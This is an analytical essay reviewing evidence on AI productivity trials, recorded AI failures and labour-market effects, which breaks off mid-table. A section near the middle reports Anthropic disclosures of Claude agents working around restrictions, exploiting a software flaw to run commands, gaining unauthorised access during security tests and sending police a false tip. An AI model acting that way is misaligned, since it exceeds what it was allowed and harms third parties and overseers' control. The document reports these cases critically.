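*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which AI made programmers slower. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes.

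The programmers listed real jobs they wanted to do. One was to fix a language tool that treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On 136 of them, the programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The study randomized tasks rather than people, so each programmer worked both with and without AI. This kept one unusually fast person from skewing the comparison, which matters in such a small group.

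Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They found that *S* was +19%, so a job that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it. The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown could be trivial or very large. The raw difference in times was 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the tasks with AI, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

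The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. It slowed them down, yet after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. The programmers could tell fairly well which jobs would take longest, so their error was specific to AI.

Their mistake probably explains how an optional tool could slow them down. Someone who knew exactly when AI would save time could have used it only then, without ever being slowed down. These programmers must often have used it when it didn't help them work faster. Some may have done so knowingly, since a few said that working with AI took less effort.

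Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their projects so well that there was little for AI to add. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, which the programmers said made AI perform worse.
- The AI was unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.
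- Much of what matters in a mature project is unwritten, so the AI didn't know it.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait, and review what the AI produced. This fits METR's finding that agents' code often needs tidying before such projects can use it.

The evidence for each explanation is weak, because 246 tasks are too few to divide into many subgroups. It's also unclear how much inexperience with Cursor contributed to the slowdown. Only 44% of the programmers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

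The programmers also reported their own times, which could have biased the results. But they thought AI was making them faster, so any bias from that belief would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

### The studies that found gains

The nearest comparison is a trial at Google. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues had 96 engineers each add a message-logging service to code they hadn't seen before. Half of them could use three AI features, including one that completes code as the engineer types. The engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114.

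By chance, the AI group had more engineers who code at least five hours a day, and such engineers tended to be faster. After adjusting for this and other differences between the engineers, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result doesn't quite rule out that AI made no difference. Bengio and colleagues cite this trial as one of three sources for their statement that AI makes programmers 20–30% faster on certain tasks, but don't mention the interval.

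Studies outside software found gains too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks like those they might do at work. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their writing 18% higher.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. Most of the gain came from newer and less skilled agents, and experienced ones gained very little. The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than through a randomised trial, so the researchers compared agents who had it with those still waiting. That comparison is valid only if the two groups' performance would have changed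 in the same way without the assistant.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also set a business problem they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. On that problem, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

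The consultants' errors show that AI can make capable people worse at a task, probably because they trusted a convincing wrong answer. The errors don't show how often this happens, since the researchers deliberately looked for a task where it would. But the consultants had no way to tell from the problem that it was different from the other 18, and people get no warning in ordinary work either.

These studies report their results in different units. If the time per task changes by a fraction *s*, the amount of work per hour changes by 1/(1 + *s*) − 1. That makes it possible to compare them:

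| Study | People | Work | Time per task | Work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals | Short writing tasks | 40% less | 67% more |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | Tasks that suited GPT-4 | 25% less | 33% more |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One set task in unfamiliar code | 21% less | 27% more |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Over 5,000 support agents | Customers' technical problems | 13% less | 15% more |
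| Becker and colleagues | 16 programmers | Their own projects | 19% more | 16% less |

### What a gain of 20–60% means

In section 2.3.1, Bengio and colleagues report that gains are usually 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces, with outliers at both ends. The ranges come from *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues don't say which studies are the outliers, but they cite two individual trials next to the review. One is METR's, and the other is *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), in which Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues found gains of 50% to 130% on five of six legal tasks.

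The passage doesn't say what the percentages measure, which a minister planning staff numbers would want to know. A 60% gain could mean that people do 60% more work per hour, so each task takes about 38% less time. It could also mean that each task takes 60% less time, so people do two and a half times as much work per hour.

Whether the 20–60% range refers to time saved or work per hour affects which studies count as outliers. The legal gains can't be reductions in time, because nothing can take 130% less time. If they refer to work per hour, they are equivalent to time savings of 33% to 57%. The legal trial is therefore an outlier if the range refers to work per hour, but not if it refers to time saved. METR's trial falls outside the range either way.

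Controlled studies may find larger gains because researchers tend to set short, self-contained tasks. In a trial by Peng and colleagues (2023), programmers with AI built a basic web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task resembles many examples in a model's training data but little of what most programmers do.

Experiments in real workplaces avoid this problem, but their measures of output can be unreliable. Cui and colleagues combined three experiments with 4,867 programmers and found that those with an AI assistant submitted 26% more code changes. Some of that increase might come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR's trial is less exposed to such splitting because the programmers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

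### One slowdown against many gains

The International AI Safety Report gives METR's trial different weights in different places. Section 1.2 sets it against the studies of consultants, writers and support agents, under a heading that calls the evidence "inconclusive". In section 2.3.1 the trial appears to be an exception to a general pattern of gains. Earlier in section 1.2, the report also cites it by mistake among large studies in other sectors that found gains, although it was small, concerned software and found a loss.

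Several studies with hundreds or thousands of participants found that AI can help people work, and a slowdown among 16 programmers doesn't contradict them. "Inconclusive" is therefore too weak a word for the evidence on whether AI can help. It is fairer for the evidence on how much AI will help a particular person with a particular job, which is what an employer needs to know.

METR's result is numerically an outlier, but calling it one could lead readers to dismiss the trial as a fluke. Published studies aren't a representative sample of working life, since researchers have often set the tasks themselves or studied less experienced workers, and have paid less attention to experts doing their usual jobs. If experts gain less from AI, their results will look more unusual among these studies than they would in a representative sample.

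The studies may not conflict, because they tested different people on different work. Differences in how well people already knew the job could explain much of the pattern. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to prompt an AI and check its answer. Someone who would need an hour to do the job alone saves 48 minutes, but an expert who could do it in 10 minutes loses two minutes. METR's earlier finding that maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors suggests that such differences are common in large software projects.

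This explanation fits the support agents, since the experienced ones gained the least. It also fits METR's programmers, who lost the most time on the work they knew best. The Google engineers seem to be an exception, because the more senior ones may have gained more from AI. But that result wasn't statistically significant, and all of the engineers were new to the code. Knowledge of the specific project may therefore matter more than general experience. None of these studies varied that knowledge at random, so this remains a hypothesis.

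*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. AI improved the agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which people taught themselves a technical subject. Access to AI improved performance on average, but the gains depended on how good people were at getting useful answers out of the AI and checking them, not on their grades or prior knowledge. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. The common finding that AI helps weaker workers most may therefore not apply to people who are weak at using AI.

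### METR's second attempt

METR measured the slowdown with the tools of early 2025, and newer results suggest that it didn't last. METR (2026) published a follow-up on 24 February, three weeks after the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out. The new trial began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first one. By then, many programmers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

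| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both new results are consistent with AI making no difference. But the estimated effect went from 19% more time to 18% less, and if the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a change that large only about 2% of the time. Something probably changed between the two trials, although the programmers who came back may not be typical of the original 16.

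METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put others off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

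If programmers hold back tasks from a trial, the trial can miss a real benefit entirely. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and that AI would halve the time for three of them and not change the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time, but if the programmer submits only the other seven tasks, the trial will measure no saving.

Two other problems are harder to correct for. Programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. Programmers also struggled to say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else while waiting for an agent.

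METR's interpretation relies on programmers' beliefs about where AI saves time, which were badly wrong in the first trial but seem to have been more informative in the second. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimated that AI reduced the time spent by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. If the tasks they held back were similar to those with large expected savings, METR is right that the trial understates the benefit. But both estimates are far below the savings many programmers report, so their reports aren't a good substitute for measurement.

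The follow-up weakens the 19% slowdown as evidence about current AI, but it does not weaken the first trial's finding about people's judgement. Experienced professionals used a tool for dozens of hours and were still wrong about whether it made them faster or slower. Employees' survey answers about how much time AI saves them and managers' impressions of pilot projects could contain the same error.

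METR is now considering other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but they would cost more per hour and reveal less about long projects. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop programmers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less realistic than their own work. METR could also assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks. But half the participants would have to give up AI altogether, which even fewer programmers are likely to accept.

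## Failures recorded in use

A trial with a few hundred tasks will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. Court rulings, news stories and company disclosures can reveal it because they draw on far more uses. They can also show what harm it caused, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

The number of reported failures is

*R* = *N* × *f* × *d*

where *N* is the number of uses, *f* is the share that go wrong, and *d* is the share of those failures that somebody notices and reports. Suppose there are 500 reports from 50 million uses. If people report one failure in 100, the system fails 0.1% of the time. If they report half of them, it fails only 0.002% of the time. Outsiders rarely know *N*, and usually nobody knows *d*.

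The number of reported failures can rise even as systems become more reliable. If the failure rate halves while use grows fivefold, there will be two and a half times as many failures to report.

### Fake precedents and a bereavement fare

The International AI Safety Report gives ten examples of unreliability in Table 2.4. Two clearly refer to events that cost people money: lawyers cited court decisions that didn't exist, and an airline's chatbot described a discount that the airline didn't offer.

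The best-known legal case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in New York. In 2023, after Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the suit, one of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and the resulting brief cited several nonexistent decisions that ChatGPT had generated. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the response was that it was real and could be found in the standard legal databases.

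Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. Mata's lawyers then submitted the supposed text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

Lawyers have kept citing cases invented by AI, although looking them up would have taken minutes. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, which had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. That many cases burden the courts, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the briefs that lawyers wrote with AI. Laboratory results can't provide that rate either. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues found that models answered at least 58% of specific questions about federal cases falsely, but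 lawyers may ask other questions and remove errors before filing.

The airline case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline did offer such a fare, but not to people who had already travelled, so it refused Moffatt's claim.

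In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including C$651 in damages. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Mata's lawyers, by contrast, had a professional duty to check what they filed.

The airline case may not belong in a list of failures by general-purpose AI. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have been an older kind of program with a badly written stock answer.

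False citations in court filings are also more likely to come to light than a chatbot's false statements to customers. The other side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to check citations, and court rulings are public. Few customers would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and many would never learn that a chatbot had misled them. This may be part of why lawyers appear so often in reports of AI failures.

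Most of the other eight examples in Table 2.4 come from research. The one on biased medical information comes from *Large Language Models Propagate Race-Based Medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023), which tested four models on nine questions. The one on agents that mismanage shared resources comes from a simulation. Tests like these show that a failure can happen, but not that it has harmed anyone.

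Several of the table's references also lead to the wrong sources. The reference for the bereavement fare leads to a paper about ChatGPT as a lawyer, and the one for arithmetic errors leads to an article on Air Canada's chatbot. The reference for fake precedents is a 2022 paper published before ChatGPT came out. The bereavement fare and the fake precedents are well documented elsewhere, but an official who follows these references will have trouble confirming them.

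### Two medical studies without patients

In section 2.2.1, Bengio and colleagues write that real-world use reveals limitations that benchmarks miss. Their example is a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. But that study, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), didn't observe real-world use.

For the relevant part of the study, the researchers chose 140 questions of the kind the public asks, most of them common web searches. The general-purpose model Flan-PaLM, a version adapted for medicine called Med-PaLM, and a group of clinicians answered them. Other clinicians then rated the answers.

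| Share of answers that | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Contained wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

The 19% seems to be Med-PaLM's 18.7%, which is the share of its answers with wrong or inappropriate content, not the share that could cause harm. On potential harm, Med-PaLM did about as well as the clinicians and Flan-PaLM did much worse. The correct figures still give reason for caution, because Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate content about 13 times as often as the clinicians' did. But both models date from 2022, so the figures are a poor guide to 2026 systems.

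In section 3.1, Bengio and colleagues cite a second study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), for the claim that models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous responses "across more than 300,000 real interactions". In the study, Bhimani, Miller and colleagues tested an AI system that telephones patients for the company Hippocratic AI. The system handles follow-up calls, patient education and administrative work, but doesn't make diagnoses.

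Despite the title, the callers were more than 6,000 nurses and doctors playing patients. They made about 307,000 test calls and flagged any errors, which other clinicians then reviewed. The calls were real conversations, but testers looking for mistakes may behave differently from people who are ill and worried.

Readers could also mistake the 300,000 calls for 300,000 bad responses. The share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the earliest version to over 99% in the latest. Leaving out these rates makes the system look much less reliable than the study found. A failure rate below 1% can still matter, since a service that made a million calls a year would give incorrect advice thousands of times.

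Both papers come mainly from companies testing their own systems, but Bengio and colleagues do not mark either one with the asterisk they use for company research.

Better evidence from real use did exist. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at clinics in Nairobi, with and without an AI assistant that checked clinicians' decisions. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. The study involved real patients and a known number of visits, but it doesn't show how reliable the AI would be by itself, because clinicians could ignore its advice.

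### What a survey of 67 agents can show

Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025, and that companies are therefore deploying many more of them. They add that even the leading agents are still unreliable enough to pose risks and to hold back deployment in many settings. For example, an agent whose failure rate fell from 20% to 10% would have improved a lot, but few hospitals would let it order drugs unsupervised.

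Tests of factual recall and long tasks support the improvement well, but evidence from actual use is weaker. To illustrate the growth in deployment, Bengio and colleagues use a chart from *The AI Agent Index* (2025), in which Casper, Bailey and colleagues surveyed 67 deployed agents. The chart shows when major agents came out and what they are for, mostly software engineering and operating a computer. But the survey dates from December 2024, so it can't show what happened after January 2025. A list of products also doesn't show how many people use each one or how often it fails.

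More deployment of agents isn't good evidence that they are reliable, since companies may also adopt them because they are cheap or because competitors have them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the section that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are scarce and lack common standards.

The International AI Safety Report's claim that autonomy makes failures more dangerous rests mainly on reasoning, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose an assistant makes a harmful mistake in 1% of the emails it drafts, and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those mistakes. One in 1,000 emails then goes out with a harmful mistake. If the assistant sends its emails without review, one in 100 does, even though the model is just as accurate.

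The safety a user gives up by switching to an agent depends on how well people were checking the AI's output before. Mata's lawyers could have caught the fake precedents but didn't. Autonomy is also partly a design choice, because a developer can make an agent ask for approval before it pays for something or sends a message.

### Booking a trip

Bengio and colleagues write that agents "cannot yet perform more complex tasks such as planning and booking travel". They cite *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind paper by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues about ethical questions, which did not test whether agents can book trips. It came out in April 2024, well over a year before the report stopped collecting evidence. They attribute this limitation to agents failing more often on longer tasks, citing METR's software tasks and the simulated office of *TheAgentCompany*, neither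 of which measured travel booking.

Just before this claim, the International AI Safety Report mentions ChatGPT Agent as an example of recent progress. It cites OpenAI's July 2025 announcement, in which the company advertised the agent as a way to plan and book travel. The announcement doesn't prove that the agent did this well, but it was a reason to look for newer evidence before writing "cannot".

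By late 2026, the claim was out of date. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Those abilities are enough to book a flight.

Whether people can depend on an agent varies with the user. If an agent gets 95% of bookings right, a family that makes two bookings a year will have about one bad booking a decade, while a travel company that makes 1,000 bookings a week will have about 50 bad ones a week.

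### Agents that carry on past a restriction

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed failures of a kind that Table 2.4 barely covers. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around restrictions on data or on their own web tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The failures occurred in the company's tests and internal work, not in customers' use, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

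According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of these cases are what Anthropic calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

The definition of reliability in section 2.2.1 covers such behaviour, since neither the developer nor the user intended it. The categories in Table 2.4 mostly don't cover it, because they describe systems that can't do something properly, and a persistent agent may be very good at its task.

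Persistence also does not fit well in section 2.2.2, on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues discuss systems whose goals conflict with what people intended, and mention a chatbot that threatened users. But they focus on severe future scenarios and refer readers to section 2.2.1 for unintended behaviour by current systems. An agent that gets around a restriction today therefore has no clear place in either section.

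This gap matters because greater capability should reduce mistakes that come from inability, but it may also help an agent find ways around an obstacle. Tests that score only the result can make the problem worse, because they count it as a success when an agent gets the right data by avoiding a fee.

Anthropic's explanation of some earlier, more serious incidents also points to causes other than inability. In July 2026, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed weak operational security, the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

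The most widely reported of the October cases is a less clear example of persistence. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the site gave none.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. The model may therefore not have violated any explicit restriction. Chatbots often make false statements, but this one was able to send its statement to the police.

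The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The case supports the concern that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acts by itself, because no person knew about the tip before the spam filter stopped it.

These cases don't show how often agents behave this way, but in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic did publish counts for the unauthorised access during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, and found three incidents. It had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

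The first search implies one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last implies one per 120 million. The estimates differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the first search covered security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, while the last also covered many other kinds of test and training. Neither gives a rate for ordinary use, especially since the models in the four incidents ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. To estimate that rate, Anthropic would have to count how often customers' agents meet a restriction and how often they then stop.

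## Adoption, productivity and jobs: evidence from the economy

If AI saves people time at work, the savings should eventually affect how much companies produce and whom they hire. In section 2.3.1, Bengio and colleagues report that studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. They also cite research that found fewer jobs for young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. The trials in which AI made people faster at particular tasks are consistent with the findings on overall employment, because a large gain on a few hours' work makes little difference to a whole economy.

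### How much people use AI at work

Bengio and colleagues report that about 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI at the end of 2024, and 46% did by the middle of 2025. These figures, from a survey by Hartley and colleagues, don't measure how many hours people spend with AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

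Businesses report less use than employees do. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. An older Census-based study cited in the International AI Safety Report put use at 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The categories don't match exactly, but use in the leading industries has clearly grown a lot.

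A count of businesses gives a five-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank, which is one reason it produces a lower figure. Employees also use AI without their employer's involvement. In Danish workplaces that did not encourage chatbots or provide tools or training, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had used one for work.

### What these figures add up to

Suppose that 46% of workers use AI for 10% of their hours, and that they produce 25% more in those hours. If they are otherwise typical workers, national output rises by

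0.46 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0115

or about 1.2%. The 46% comes from the survey, and 25% is within the usual range for experiments in real workplaces. The 10% is only an assumption.

Danish data suggest the result is about the right size. Chatbot users there reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. If 46% of all workers saved that much, they would save about 1.3% of the economy's working hours.

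A 1.2% gain is worth a great deal of money, but it would be hard to detect in national statistics. Spread over the two and a half years from ChatGPT's release to mid-2025, it would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Growth often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

The gain is small mainly because people use AI for so few of their hours. If 80% of workers used the same tools for 40% of their time, with the same 25% gain, output would rise by 8%. The calculation also assumes that people spend the saved time productively.

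### The Danish study

Bengio and colleagues cite the wrong paper for the Danish employment result. They cite *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), a survey of which workers used ChatGPT and why. The result comes from the same economists' *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

For that paper, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accounting, teaching and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to June 2024 and calculated

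effect = (change among chatbot users) − (change among non-users)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as inflation. The estimated effects on pay and hours were zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workplaces where many people used chatbots also had the same trends in total employment as those where few did.

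This is strong evidence that early chatbots had little effect on users' pay and hours, but it doesn't measure what the International AI Safety Report calls "overall employment". The study covered 11 occupations and compared groups within them. If AI had made every employer more cautious about hiring, both groups would have changed together and the estimate would still have been zero.

The result for pay is also weak evidence about whether chatbots are useful. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that workers receive only 3–7% of their productivity gains as higher earnings. A saving of 2.8% of hours would then raise pay by 0.08–0.2%, too little for the study to detect. Hours needn't fall either, because people can spend the time they save on other work. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85% of chatbot users did so.

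### The US study

The American result comes from a 2025 report by Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues for the Budget Lab at Yale, which they describe in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. They examined how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from highly exposed jobs had not grown.

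The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The researchers say their method would detect a large disruption to jobs but might miss a small one.

As a rough illustration, suppose that people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs make up 3% of all workers. If their employment fell by 16%, total employment would fall by only about 0.5%, even if none of those who lost their jobs found other work. That could be a serious problem for the young people involved without noticeably changing the national mix of jobs.

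### What an exposure measure can detect

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could technically do or assist. In the best-known method, Eloundou and colleagues rate individual tasks on questions such as whether a language model could halve the time they take without loss of quality, then combine the ratings for each occupation. Bengio and colleagues cite a study, based on a different measure, in which about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed.

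Researchers can use these ratings to see whether more exposed occupations have grown more slowly than less exposed ones. The ratings don't show whether anyone in those occupations uses AI, or whether it replaces workers or helps them. Gimbel and colleagues found little correlation between exposure and actual use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, although Claude's users do an unusual amount of coding.

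If occupations exposed to AI do shrink, AI may not be the reason. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) explains that these occupations also tend to be more sensitive to the wider economy. An economic slowdown could therefore look like an effect of AI.

Steady employment doesn't show that AI is useless, either. Suppose AI lets workers produce *g* per cent more per hour, and that their employers lower prices by about the same percentage. If demand grows by *ε* per cent for each 1% fall in price, then for small gains

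change in employment ≈ (*ε* − 1) × *g*

With a 4% productivity gain, employment falls by about 2% if *ε* is 0.5, stays the same if *ε* is 1, and rises by about 4% if *ε* is 2. So the same improvement in the tools can destroy jobs in one industry and create them in another. Bengio and colleagues make the same point and cite evidence from freelance markets, where demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

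### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of job losses comes from ADP, the largest US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers each month at firms that had used ADP continuously since January 2021. They divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6–9%. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% from its peak.

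The paper's headline figure is a 16% relative decline. It compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs, after accounting for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a fall in sales. It doesn't mean 16% of these workers lost their jobs, because employers may have hired fewer young people instead.

The relative decline has grown with each version of the paper. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) reports that it was 13% in the August 2025 version, which Bengio and colleagues cite. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data up to June 2026, puts it at 19%. It finds no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

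Two other studies in section 2.3.1 reached similar conclusions. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum used American résumés and job advertisements and found declining employment among junior workers. Klein Teeselink studied Britain and found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Both studies rely on less direct evidence than payroll records. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, for example, inferred which firms had adopted AI from the skills listed in their job advertisements, so they could miss firms whose staff simply use ChatGPT.

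Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks but grew where it mostly helps people do them, which is evidence that AI caused the decline. The decline remained when they left out computer occupations, so technology companies' over-hiring of programmers during the pandemic doesn't fully explain it.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics have nevertheless blamed interest rates, overhiring and remote work. Controlling for firm-wide shocks addresses only part of this objection. If a company cuts its software team because interest rates have risen, but keeps its warehouse staff, the cut will still look like an effect of exposure to AI.

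The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation, because the gap began to open in late 2022 and early 2023, when employers had barely had time to reorganise work around ChatGPT. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the deterioration started even earlier.

Danish data pose the most serious challenge. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at much the same rates as others. If AI were replacing junior staff, the decline should have been larger where people used it. However, the data end in December 2024, and American employers may have behaved differently or used more capable tools since then.

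New American studies haven't settled the question:

- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. It didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed.

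The two results are compatible, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less than expected but is not unemployed, and a problem confined to certain degrees may not change the average for all graduates. This could also explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in pay, since they measured only the salaries of people who had jobs in exposed occupations and so left out those who failed to get one.

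Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early-Career Jobs* reports that Ireland's finance ministry found significantly weaker job growth over two years in the sectors most exposed to AI. Employment in finance and in information technology still grew by around 4%.

The worsening job market for young people in occupations exposed to AI is well documented, at least in the United States, but how much AI has contributed to it is much less certain.

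### Three explanations for a missing effect

When a study finds no effect on employment, pay or national output, there are three plausible explanations, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI helps people only a little | Even heavy users and well-prepared firms gain little, and effects stay small as use spreads |
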